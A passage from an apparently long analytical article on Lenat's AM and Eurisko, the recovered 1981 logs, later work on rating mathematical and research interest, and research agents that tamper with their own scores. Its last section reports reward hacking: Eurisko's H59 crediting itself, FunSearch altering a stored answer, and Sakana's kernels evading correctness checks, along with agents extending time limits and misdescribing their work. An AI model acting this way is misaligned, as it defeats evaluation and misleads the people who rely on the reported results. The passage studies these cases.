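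Some definitions of specification gaming don't require intent. DeepMind (2020) defines it as behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. One of its examples is a student who copies someone else's homework, which is deliberate, but the definition doesn't require that. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post introducing a list of such cases, explicitly includes evolutionary algorithms that exploit the measure used to select them. It counts only clear hacks, not solutions that are merely poor. H59 meets both standards because it had an almost perfect rating and had discovered nothing.

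The choice of word matters most because it affects the remedy. Deleting H59 would be enough if it was a cheat, but if selection produced it, the cause would remain, because the list of discoverers is still open to every heuristic and the names on it still gain Worth. A later change to some other rule could then produce the same trick. Lenat seems to have seen it this way, since he wrote of preventing a "generic type" of manipulation and changed the program's design. Unlike a person caught cheating, H59 could not study the new safeguard and look for a way around it, though another of Eurisko's altered heuristics might have got around it by accident.

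## What do later rebuilds and the recovered source code show?

Almost everything known about AM and Eurisko comes from Lenat, who never published the code of either program. Ken Haase provided an independent check in the mid-1980s by rebuilding much of Eurisko at MIT. A second check became possible in 2023, when Lenat's old computer files surfaced, including source code for both programs and logs of Eurisko's runs.

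### Haase's Cyrano

Haase described his program, Cyrano, in April 1986. He had studied Lenat's papers, talked to Lenat occasionally, and used Eurisko for some hours at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. He is therefore an outside witness that Eurisko ran, although he doesn't report what it did in those sessions.

The first version of Cyrano copied most of Eurisko's control structure and its way of storing concepts. It duplicated about half of the performance Lenat reported for AM. Starting from operations on sets, Cyrano reached numbers and operations on them. Haase doesn't say whether it also found primes or unique factorization.

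Haase's result is the best independent evidence that a program of AM's kind can work. It also suggests that Lenat's descriptions were more usable than Ritchie and Hanna had feared. The missing half may reflect gaps in those descriptions, or Haase may have moved on to a new design before getting that far. His result can't show who or what deserves the credit, because a copy of AM's methods that starts from similar concepts inherits whatever advantages Lenat built in.

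Haase thought that exhaustive search would eventually have found some of AM's best-known operations. By his count, multiplication was one step away from AM's starting concepts, and "Divisors-of" was five steps away. He was more impressed that AM defined numbers and primes and then built further concepts from them.

### New concepts as raw material

Haase concluded that the most important thing for a discovery program to get right was reusing the concepts it forms. By March 1987, he was calling this requirement closure. The concepts must be usable as inputs to the process that formed them, or the program gets stuck at one level of sophistication.

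AM's heuristic for defining the overlap of two concepts illustrates closure because it takes classes as input and produces a class, so it can run again on its own result. Another heuristic restricts an operation to an interesting part of its domain. When AM restricted addition to primes, the result was an operation it could study like any other, and this led it to Goldbach's conjecture.

Canonize, the operation AM used to get from bags to numbers, failed the test because it never recorded the groups of same-sized bags for later heuristics to examine.

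Cyrano's replacement for Canonize makes the groups themselves into concepts. Given a relation, it maps each thing to the class of everything that thing bears the relation to. For "same size", a list of five items maps to the class of all five-item lists, which serves as the number five. Operations on lists also carry over to these classes, so joining lists becomes addition, because joining a two-item list to a three-item list always gives a five-item list. Haase expected the program to apply the same method to numbers and reach modular arithmetic, which groups numbers by their remainders, but it had not done so yet.

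He also gave Cyrano a uniform way to test conjectures. For example, to test whether squaring preserves the relation "greater than", the program would collect pairs of squarings in which one input is greater than the other and check whether the same holds for their outputs. One counterexample refutes the conjecture, and a set number of positive examples confirms it. This method expresses every conjecture as the inclusion of one class in another, a form that the rest of the program can use.

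Closure keeps a program going but doesn't ensure good results. For example, AM's loop of composing Compose with itself fully satisfied closure. Haase wrote that most concepts reached by unguided search would be dead ends, even if they looked suitable for further work. He agreed with Lenat that a program would eventually have to revise its own heuristics, because different choices become productive as its vocabulary grows.

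Haase called the problem of choosing between concepts "unknown lands" because Cyrano had not advanced far enough for him to learn anything about it. The program had one test, which tried a new grouping on a random sample and rejected it if the groups were too large and overlapping to distinguish much. Haase had also dropped Eurisko's numerical priorities. Cyrano instead carried out all the tasks in a related class, sometimes in random order. This might have shown whether a discovery program needs ratings of interest, but Haase reported no discoveries from the redesigned version.

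### The source code

When people asked Lenat about the programs in later years, he said he had kept no copies. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (2023), by a Lisp programmer known as white-flame, describes how copies were found. In November 2023, white-flame was discussing a passage in Lenat's thesis that lists the files to take for readers who want to "steal AM". A search for those file names led to SAILDART, Bruce Baumgart's online archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. The archive held Lenat's files from his time at Stanford and had kept them behind a password until his death.

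The AM files may not work together. White-flame notes in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977* that Lenat had split one of the four files named in the thesis in two, and that another is much newer than the rest. The archive also has older versions, which may be needed. The files could also be compared with the 1975 printout of Lenat's code in Stanford's library. White-flame reports no run of AM. If someone gets it working, they could do the experiment Lenat skipped, removing the interestingness rules one group at a time.

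Eurisko's code looked as if it might be complete, and a programmer called seveno4 got it running "with almost no changes" on Medley, a modern version of the Interlisp system. Anyone can now download the program from seveno4's page, which includes instructions. But neither seveno4 nor white-flame says what the program discovered, so the rerun confirms only that the code runs.

The archive also contains files on the war game. According to *eurisko lives*, a 2024 thread on a forum for Traveller players, the people restoring Eurisko had promised to release that material later. A rerun of the fleet design would be especially useful because its result could be compared with the fleet published in 1981.

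### Eurisko at work in March 1981

So far, the logs have been more informative than the rerun. They come from Lenat's files, but the program printed them as it ran, and he didn't prepare them for readers.

In a log from 20 March 1981, Lenat (1981) recorded Eurisko applying a heuristic called H1 to itself. H1 looks for operations that sometimes produce something valuable but usually don't, and proposes more specialized versions of them. In the printed code, "usually don't" means that fewer than a fifth of the results have high Worth. H1 met its own condition, so Eurisko made five altered copies of it.

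Two of the five changes affected only a label or a number that controls when a message prints. At task 137, H1 and all five copies fired on H1, and the program printed the same proposal six times. This supports Lenat's remark that many altered heuristics behaved just like the original. They could also waste time, since each of the six rules added its own task to the agenda.

These runs can't confirm that Eurisko rediscovered the primes, because it already had the concept. On 24 March, Lenat (1981) had the program initialize itself fully, and it immediately began looking for examples of perfect squares. The other two logs start in much the same way, and primes, even numbers and odd numbers follow soon after.

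After task 118 on 20 March, Eurisko got stuck in a function that checks a list for repeated items, because the function had no stopping condition. Lenat, or whoever was at the keyboard, interrupted it several times, added the missing condition and let the run continue. This was ordinary debugging and didn't steer Eurisko towards a discovery, but the same session includes hand edits to two heuristics.

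### Worth and credit in the logs

The logs show how much a unit's Worth affected the priority of tasks on the agenda. A log of 29 March in SAILDART (1981) includes tasks to look for uses or examples of newly created units. New units with Worths of 71, 150 and 814 led to tasks with priorities of 386, 426 and 758. Each priority is the average, rounded down, of the unit's Worth and 702, which is apparently the Worth of H4, the heuristic that proposes such tasks. By this formula, a new copy of a heuristic with a Worth of 999 would have led to a follow-up task with a priority of 850.

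The unit with a Worth of 814 was a copy of H19, a heuristic with a Worth of only 150 that deletes new units if they duplicate old ones. While trying to generalize H19, Eurisko picked its Worth slot at random and wrote in a larger number. In these logs, specializing a number always makes it smaller, and both attempts to generalize one made it much larger. An attempt to generalize a heuristic could therefore inflate its rating for no good reason. H19 promptly flagged the copy for deletion as a duplicate, but the next task still searched for uses of it.

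Eurisko also rated some conjectures partly by the Worth of the heuristic that proposed them. In H1's code, half of a conjecture's Worth depended on how close the success rate of the operation it concerned was to one in ten. The other half was the average of H1's Worth and the operation's, so when H1 made a conjecture about itself, that half depended only on H1's own Worth.

Each task in the 20 March log lists the heuristics to credit for it. These names were part of the heuristics' code, where Eurisko could change them by accident. When H1 and its five copies each proposed a task, four copies were credited under their own names, but the credit for the fifth, H1-2, went to H1. H1-2's task is recognisable because a random change had put "SubSlots" in place of "Specializations". Later, at task 153, Eurisko made another copy of H1 whose code credited H1-2.

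Credit could also count against a heuristic. The log includes part of H2, which runs after a task has created new units. H2 looks up the heuristics listed as the units' "Creditors" and picks out any whose results have never been useful. If such a heuristic's Worth has fallen to 175 or less, H2 runs rules meant to draw lessons from the failure, then deletes the heuristic. This supports Lenat's account of how Eurisko learned from bad heuristics.

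### H59 and the protected layer

H59, the heuristic that added its name to other heuristics' conjectures, doesn't appear in the first 167 tasks of the 20 March log or the first 251 of the 29 March log. None of these accounts of the recovery mentions a search for H59 or for the protected code Lenat added afterwards, and it is unknown whether either survives in the archive.

The logs make Lenat's story more believable. The Creditors slot could hold several names, as the story requires, and in March 1981 Eurisko could change both Worths and the names that received credit. Credit may also have raised Worth, the step Lenat never described. H1's Worth rose from 705 to 707 within eight tasks, and H1 received credit for several of them, but the log doesn't show the code responsible. H2 would have been little use against H59, because H2 deleted only heuristics with very low Worth.

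The logs also help to date H59. On 29 March the highest plain number was H19, so if Lenat numbered heuristics in order, H59 appeared between then and his work on the war game in June. But he called H59 one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, and those Eurisko creates in these logs have names such as H1-5 and H19-4. Perhaps he meant that H59 was one of the first that seemed worth keeping, and gave it a number of its own.

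### Which claims have independent support?

The table sorts the main claims about the two programs by the evidence for them.

| Claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A program like AM can get from sets to numbers and arithmetic | Confirmed by a rebuild | Haase's Cyrano |
| Eurisko used heuristics to alter heuristics, often trivially | Confirmed by original records | 1981 logs |
| Worth affected which tasks Eurisko did first | Confirmed by original records | 1981 logs and the code printed in them |
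| Eurisko's fleet won in 1981 by exploiting loopholes | Supported from outside, but not by a rerun | the published fleet and the organiser's complaints |
| About two dozen of AM's 200 new concepts were significant | Lenat's word | his thesis |
| AM slowed down by various amounts when he changed its scoring | Lenat's word | informal tests in his thesis |
| Eurisko found valuable new heuristics and microchip designs | Lenat's word | his papers |
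| H59 reached 999, another heuristic deleted itself, and protected code followed | Lenat's word, though the logs make H59 plausible | his 1983 paper |
| Eurisko deserved 40 per cent of the credit for the fleet | Lenat's word | his own estimate |
| The interestingness rules produced AM's successes | In dispute | no test with the rules removed |
| AM found the primes by looking at numbers with very few divisors | In dispute | Lenat's printed record against Haase's account |
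| Details of the fleets and the tournament rules | In dispute | Lenat's stories against rulebooks and players' memories |

The archival evidence favors Lenat's account of how AM found the primes, which is that it looked at extreme cases. *Designing a Rule System That Searches for Scientific Discoveries* (Lenat and Harris, 1977) gave the same account less than a year after the thesis. Lenat wrote or co-wrote both, so a rerun of AM would be better evidence.

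The same draft also helps date Eurisko. Lenat says in a covering note that he is finalizing the design of AM's successor, and the title page lists him at Carnegie Mellon, so he did some of the early work there rather than at Stanford.

Stanford's library holds three pages by Hayes-Roth (1983) that may be another contemporary assessment. They are catalogued as *Revuew of Doug Lenat's EURISKO Project*, in a folder of project reviews from the university's Heuristic Programming Project. They date from May 1983, the year Lenat published the story of H59, and are open to researchers.

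## Can programs now judge better what is worth investigating?

Programs have become far better at mathematics since AM. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, and Anthropic's Claude produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) cites both as work towards goals that people had already stated. AM set its own goals, and it had to rate ideas before it was clear what they would lead to. Researchers have since tried to improve on its ratings, at first with better formulas and more recently with language models and records of what people value.

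### Measuring interest instead of passing it along

*On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, a 2000 survey by Colton, Bundy and Walsh, counts 43 heuristics that AM used to judge a concept's interest, 33 of which passed on interest from somewhere else, such as a closely related concept. When a user named a concept, these rules spread the user's interest to related concepts, and the survey concludes that users did much to shape AM's search. This may overstate the user's part in the best-known case, the primes, since AM had already raised its rating of them when the user named them. But even without a user's influence, a rule that passes on interest doesn't test whether the original concept deserved any.

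Colton's own program, HR, calculated more of its ratings from facts about the concepts. It worked on graphs, numbers and small algebraic systems, and stored each concept as a table of examples. One measure gave concepts higher ratings if their tables were small, another if they sorted the examples into groups in an unusual way, and a third if they were built from few earlier concepts. The user set the weight of each measure.

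When two concepts had identical tables, HR conjectured that they were equivalent and sent the conjecture to a theorem prover. It rated the conjecture as more surprising if the two concepts had been built from different earlier concepts, and used the length of the proof as a sign of difficulty. These results affected the ratings of the concepts themselves. If the prover failed, another program looked for a counterexample. HR added any counterexample to its data and recalculated everything, which could reveal an earlier mistake about a concept.

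HR found 14 number sequences missing from the standard encyclopedia of sequences, and its developers believed 13 of them were new to mathematics. It also found theorems about them, for example that if a number's divisors add up to a prime, it has a prime number of divisors. (The divisors of 16 add up to 31, and there are five of them.) AM had no comparable result that was both new and proved.

Someone still had to interpret the measures. Colton and colleagues use the even primes as an example. Two programs could both count a single example of the concept, but one might rate it as interesting because it leads to the conjecture that 2 is the only even prime, while the other might rate it as dull because it has only one example.

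### Compression progress

Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, wanted a single definition in place of a list of measures. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, imagines an observer that stores everything it has seen and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Data are interesting to this observer while it is getting better at compressing them:

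I(D, O(t)) ~ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

Here D is the data and O(t) is the observer at time t. B, which he calls beauty, is how simple the data look to that observer, so it rises as the number of bits needed to encode them falls. Interest, I, is the rate at which B changes. A program can approximate this by rewarding itself each time it improves its compressor:

reward = C(p<sub>old</sub>, h) − C(p<sub>new</sub>, h)

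C is the number of bits a compressor needs, h is everything observed so far, and p<sub>old</sub> and p<sub>new</sub> are the compressor before and after the improvement. Both versions must encode the same history, because otherwise a run of easy data would look like progress.

Suppose an observer can encode long runs of a single digit but hasn't yet learned to spot repeated blocks. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the formula.

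| 1,000 binary digits | Bits needed before learning | Bits needed after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Random digits | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A random block of 50 digits, repeated 20 times | 1,000 | 70 | 930 |
| The same repeated block, seen again later | 20 | 20 | 0 |

In Schmidhuber's examples, an agent that sits in the dark can predict everything and one that watches a screen of white noise can predict nothing, so neither has anything left to learn.

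This rule would have stopped AM from continuing to investigate the empty set, because a compressor would have captured the general pattern after a few cases and received no credit for the rest.

An endless supply of different trivial patterns would be harder to deal with. In an example from *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010), every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains noise. The agent learns to open the next red box. That is sensible if the agent has nothing else to do, but it would keep opening red boxes even if none of the patterns mattered to anyone. The reward also comes only after the agent has learned something, so to choose well beforehand, it must predict where it will make progress. It can do that for boxes only because it has opened similar ones.

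### Language models as judges of interest

*OMNI* (2023) takes its standard of interestingness from people instead of from the learner's own progress. It assumes that language models have absorbed a good deal about what people find worth doing from the enormous amounts of human writing they were trained on. OMNI uses a language model to judge which tasks would be interesting for a learning agent, and combines that judgment with a measure of which tasks the agent can learn.

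In a successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a model also invents the tasks and writes the code for their simulated worlds. The archive of earlier tasks is too long for the model to consider all at once, so each new task gets a second check. The program retrieves the most similar earlier tasks, and a model decides whether the new one is interesting compared with them, for instance because it is novel, surprising or worthwhile. The ability to compare the content of two tasks is an advance on AM, which could not interpret its own reasons.

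It is hard to know whether a language model is a good judge of what is worth investigating. Research agents also use language models this way. Gangloff mentions the AI Scientist, which goes from idea to finished paper and has a language model judge its own ideas. He notes that such systems treat the model's judgments as the standard without comparing them with what people choose.

### A measure learned from a textbook

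Lenat never tested AM with its interestingness rules removed. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports a test close to this one on a modern system, FERMAT. FERMAT builds definitions and conjectures with a fixed set of operations, much as HR did, and a theorem prover checks the conjectures. The researchers keep the operations the same while changing the measure of interest that determines what FERMAT works on.

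For number theory, the external standard is a list of 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. A run lasts 60 seconds and scores one point for each item it rediscovers. The researchers also made a list of 67 items for a finite field, a number system with 27 elements.

They compared random choice with several of HR's measures and with measures that GPT-4o wrote in one attempt. They also evolved new measures, each a short Python program, by having a language model repeatedly rewrite the programs that had scored best. One version of this search, FunSearch, came from earlier work. The other, EvoAbstract, also extracted useful pieces of code for later programs to reuse.

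| How FERMAT chose what to work on | Starting from zero, "next number" and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's novelty measure | 4.5 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| HR's preference for simple constructions | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Several HR measures, equally weighted | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o's measures, average of 64 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
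| GPT-4o's best measure | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Best measure from FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Best measure from EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The choice of measure matters. When the search started from basic arithmetic, the evolved measures found about five times as many textbook items as random choice. But most of the hand-written measures barely beat random choice, and the one that did well simply gave higher scores to concepts built in fewer steps. This gives some support to Dietterich's suspicion that much of AM's success came from its operators rather than its criteria for interest.

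HR's novelty measure does poorly in the table, but the new version of the measure may be the cause. The formula as printed gives a higher score to a concept whose examples match those of many other concepts, which is the reverse of HR's definition.

The test also favors the evolved measures, because the search kept the programs that found the most textbook items and the table counts items from the same textbook. A measure tuned to the concepts in that book could score well here and still be useless in an unexplored field. Even the best result covers only 13 per cent of the list.

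Some of the remaining failures resemble AM's. GPT-4o's measures tended to give high ratings to concepts with many connections, including irrelevant early ones, which led the program further and further from the textbook. The evolved measures rated equality much too highly, so the program produced many redundant or empty statements. Runs that started from basic arithmetic reached the primes, but by then the program had so many other concepts that the useful steps involving primes were hard to find.

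### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff asks whether people can tell that a result is interesting when it is first proved. He used Mathlib, a large library of machine-checked mathematics, and took three things as signs that mathematicians found a theorem interesting: listing it among the main results of its file, putting it on a curated list such as "100 theorems", or naming it. Contributors had marked 3,205 theorems as main results and named 1,684.

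He then tried to predict these choices from features of the theorem, including the length of the proof compared with the statement and the depth of the chain of earlier results it depends on. For comparison, a 32-billion-parameter language model rated how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem. Each score below is the chance that, given a theorem people singled out and another from the same subfield, a method ranks the singled-out one higher. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

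| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of earlier results alone | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| All features known at the time of proof | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Language model, shown the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Features and language model together | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

Adding information about how later theorems used the result made no measurable difference. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a better AM, because much of what makes a theorem stand out is present before later theorems use it. All three groups of choices shared most of the pattern, and part of it carried over to two other libraries of formal mathematics.

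New definitions were much harder to judge. Mathlib's contributors list 2,735 of its 43,306 human-written definitions as main ones. The features scored only 60.9 per cent on definitions and the language model 54.9 per cent, while a measure of later use scored 67.7 per cent. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for their content and definitions for what they make possible. AM mainly produced definitions, so it was attempting the kind of judgement these methods do worst.

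He also tested the features on close alternatives, using a language model to write dull variants of 1,467 theorems, for example by weakening or specializing them. AM produced many ideas like these, such as its restricted versions of multiplication. After he removed the trivial variants, the features picked out the real theorem 62 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for the language model and 26 per cent for chance. But most of the features' success came from the text preceding the theorem in its file, which people had written to lead up to it. Without that text, their accuracy was 33 per cent in a test where chance was 21 per cent, and even this small advantage disappeared when he tried kinds of variant they had not been trained on.

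Gangloff used models from 2024 as judges, and a current one might do better. His standard also has limits, because people sometimes single out a theorem for teaching or out of custom.

### Problems written by people and by models

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) recruited 63 people online to rate how interesting competition problems were, from 0 to 100, after thinking about each for at least a minute. The 18 problems included hand-written variants and a deliberately dull one, "What is 28 + 13?" Twelve language models rated the same problems many times.

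The models' average ratings accounted for 48 to 78 per cent of the variation in the human averages. When the researchers split the participants into two groups, one group's averages accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the other's. By this standard, the best models' ratings matched the human averages about as closely as the two groups' averages matched each other.

The reasoning models did not always find problems interesting for the same reasons people did. Difficulty accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation in how interesting a typical person found a problem, compared with 90 per cent or more for the models. A research program that treated difficulty as interest might end up working on hard but pointless problems.

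Models and people agreed less about problems that models had written. Three models wrote 90 competition problems. The researchers removed the invalid ones, and 30 new participants rated a selection of the rest without being told their source. People found many of the problems engaging, with average ratings of about 60. But even the closest model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.336 with people's, accounting for about 11 per cent of the variation. The models that had agreed best with people about human-written problems did no better than the others on these.

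This looks very much like the fault AM had, though the evidence is thin. The reported statistics imply that the comparison covered only about two dozen problems, so the correlation could be due to chance. The first set of problems was also chosen to vary, and it is easier to agree on which of two problems is more interesting when one is as simple as 28 + 13. A fair comparison would mix human-written and model-written problems of similar quality and collect many more ratings of each.

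### Ratings before and after an idea is carried out

A research idea can be tested more rigorously than a competition problem, because someone can carry it out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 expert researchers and randomly assigned each an idea written by another expert or by a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before the experiments and again after they were finished.

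*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a later study of how research ideas develop, lists the changes:

| Rating | Change for model-written ideas | Change for expert-written ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, the model-written ideas scored higher on expected effectiveness, by 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards they scored lower, by 4.13 to 4.78, but this difference was small enough to be due to chance. The scores of the model-written ideas fell much more than those of the other ideas, and this larger fall was not due to chance.

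The study shows that model-written ideas can look better on paper than they turn out to be, even to experts. It doesn't show that model judges are worse than human ones, because people gave these ratings. One reason the model's ideas looked better than they were may be how they were selected. For each topic, the system generated 4,000 rough ideas, removed duplicates and ran a tournament in which a model repeatedly compared pairs. An idea can win by being good or by having qualities that lead the judge to overrate it, and with thousands of entrants, some will have those qualities to a high degree. If the same qualities impress human reviewers, their first ratings will also be too high and will fall after the experiments. The experts didn't select their own ideas this way, so the tournament may explain some of the difference between the two groups.

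Experiments also change what reviewers pay attention to. Once reviewers have results to examine, they no longer have to speculate about whether an idea will work, and they apply a stricter standard. But this affects both groups of ideas, so it can't by itself explain why one group's scores fell so much further.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which models reviewing papers gave too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty, compared with expert reviewers. A research agent guided by such a reviewer would tend to produce sound work that adds little new.

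### Can a model predict which experiment will succeed?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports that two leading models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing when asked which of two research ideas would work better, even with access to related papers. A system trained for the task reached 63.6 per cent accuracy on a set of 35 ideas that researchers had carried out.

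More recent models do better, at least on well-understood tasks. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for eight old machine-learning competitions. Five models then predicted the score after each change, given the current program, its score and the new code. The researchers analysed the 269 changes with usable results.

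| Model | Variation accounted for (R²) | Correct about improvement or decline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 69% |

If predictions and results both follow a bell curve, the idea a model ranks highest will bring, on average, a fraction √R² of the gain from the best idea. That fraction is √0.49, or 70 per cent, for Opus 5.5 and 36 per cent for Kimi K3. A ranking of this quality is well worth having when each experiment takes hours, but it can't replace the experiments.

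The results varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 accounted for 94 per cent of the variation when the task was to classify abusive comments and 39 per cent when it was to identify dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra ranged from 81 per cent down to 2 per cent. A research agent would start a new task with no indication of how accurate its judgements would be.

Prediction was probably easier here than it would be in real research, for two reasons. The researchers asked for changes that would lower the score as well as changes that would raise it, so the outcomes varied more than they would in a project where every proposal is meant to help. People have also discussed these competitions publicly for years, so a language model has probably been trained on some of that discussion.

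A program that judges its own ideas could earn undeserved credit by favoring them, without altering records the way Eurisko's H59 did. Bansal and colleagues also tested for this favoritism by comparing each model's optimism about its own ideas with the other models' optimism about the same ideas. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range from −0.06 to 0.08, so any favoritism was very small.

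They note that earlier studies did find that model judges rated their own output higher, and that part of the effect disappeared once researchers allowed for the quality of the answers. The two findings may be compatible, because predicting a score that a training run will soon reveal leaves less room for a model to favor its own output than judging whether an essay is good or an idea is exciting.

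### What models propose when they choose for themselves

A program's judgement also affects what it proposes. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave language models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They compared the proposals with the papers that researchers in those areas published in 2026.

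For each paper and proposal, a model summarised the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another model checked which of these matched, and rarer matches counted for more. Human papers covered only about 14 per cent of one another's ideas in research on machine-learning systems, so Zhong and colleagues used the overlap between human papers as the baseline. The proposals reached 18 per cent of that baseline on average, and 26 per cent of the corresponding baseline for the literature they cited. The proposals were much more likely to share a problem or motivation with a human paper than an approach or a plan.

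A good proposal can have a low match, because an excellent idea that nobody else had would score nothing. The researchers therefore asked experts to compare proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Those with no counterpart among the human papers did worst.

That last result is close to what Lenat saw in AM, whose work got worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. The evidence has some weaknesses. Nobody carried out the proposals, and experts may be too sceptical of unfamiliar ideas. Several of the models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, were small and inexpensive, and the best current models might propose better research. However, more information about the field didn't help much, and neither did generating up to 17 times as many proposals.

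A second comparison points the same way but adds little. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) estimates the impact of model-written ideas from the citations of similar papers. The average estimate was 0.387 for these ideas and 0.492 for human papers that followed up the same earlier work. In a test on human papers, the method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.155 with actual citations.

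### Does AM's fault remain?

Language models judge what is worth investigating much better than AM's rules did. On this evidence, though, they share AM's fault of judging less well when something is unlike the examples from which their standards came, although the difference has to be greater before the fault appears. They are good at recognising important theorems and interesting competition problems of the kind people write, but much weaker at judging new definitions and, apparently, problems that models write.

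Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, provide the strongest evidence to the contrary. They trained language models to predict which of two papers would receive more citations, using 720,341 pairs matched by field and date. The resulting models, called Scientific Judge, are given only titles and abstracts. Each pair is shown in both orders, and a model must pick the right paper both times, so one that guessed each time would score 25 per cent.

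The 30-billion-parameter version of the judge scored 82.7 per cent on papers from its training period and 83.1 per cent on later papers, from 2025, which suggests that it had learned more than the fashions of the training period. Some of the gains also held for papers published after the original language model's release, which it could not have seen. The judge also improved at predicting reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference, from 76.8 to 88.5 per cent, although nobody had trained it on reviews.

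Tong and colleagues also trained a version of the judge on computer science alone, and some of its skill carried over to other subjects. Its score in physics rose from 64.4 to 70.9 per cent. Training on all fields had raised it to 81.2 per cent, so well over half of that improvement depended on having seen physics papers.

Gangloff found a similar result for mathematics. His language model was slightly better at identifying the theorems that authors highlighted in papers from late 2025 and 2026 than in papers from 2010 to 2018, so its success wasn't simply due to memorizing which results had become famous.

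These findings are strong evidence against the idea that such judges work only on material they have already seen. But people wrote almost all of the papers, chose which projects to finish and described the results in the abstracts. A research agent has to judge its own unfinished ideas, most of which no person would have chosen to pursue. AM's early ratings may likewise have looked good because most of the candidates it was rating were good.

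Tong and colleagues took a step towards the harder case by training a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose follow-up ideas to published papers. It wrote several ideas for each paper, Scientific Judge compared every pair, and the training rewarded the ideas that won most often. Three other language models then compared Scientific Thinker's ideas from before and after training, and chose the later ones 81.5 per cent of the time.

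A control experiment makes this less impressive. The researchers repeated the training with an ordinary language model as the judge, which had scored only 58.1 per cent at predicting citations, against 77.3 per cent for the version of Scientific Judge used in the main experiment. Ideas from the model trained this way still won 73.0 per cent of the comparisons, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the judge's training in what scientists value. Scientific Thinker may have learned to propose better research, or it may have learned to write proposals that language models rate highly. Nobody has carried out its ideas, and the model-written ideas in Si's study did badly when they were carried out.

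## Do today's research agents tamper with their own scores?

Some do, although few have had as direct a method as H59, which added its own name to the lists used for Eurisko's Worth ratings. Recent systems have changed the reference answer in a test, evaded correctness checks, extended their own time limits and misdescribed their work to other models. How closely a case resembles H59 depends on whether the system could edit its score directly or only influence it, whether anyone used that score to select or train the system, and how people discovered the tampering.

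### Altered answers and skipped checks

The closest match is FunSearch, a Google DeepMind method from 2023 in which a language model keeps rewriting the programs that score best. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a recollection by Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, that the search also cheated by finding the correct answer in the computer's memory and changing it to make it easier to match.

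This was score tampering, and it arose much as H59 did. The developers used a pretrained language model, so the score only determined which programs survived. Novikov says the models of that time were very simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem. He doesn't say how the team noticed the altered answer. The tampering doesn't cast doubt on the cap sets, because anyone can check that no three of the points lie on a line.

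In February 2025 the start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to rewrite kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on graphics chips. The system saved improved versions and combined them into better ones. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, quotes the company as reporting kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard ones. People who tried them disagreed. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, one user measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the discrepancy to a subtle error in the code.

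Sakana then said, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that the system had exploited a flaw in how the evaluation code used memory, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The kernels couldn't write their own timings, but a kernel that skips the calculation runs fast, and without the check it wasn't penalized for doing so. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a similar common trick, in which a kernel does nothing and passes because the evaluation reads its output from reused memory.

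Sakana thanked an outside reader for finding the problem, in an update reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*. It had therefore published the speed-ups before it knew that some were false.

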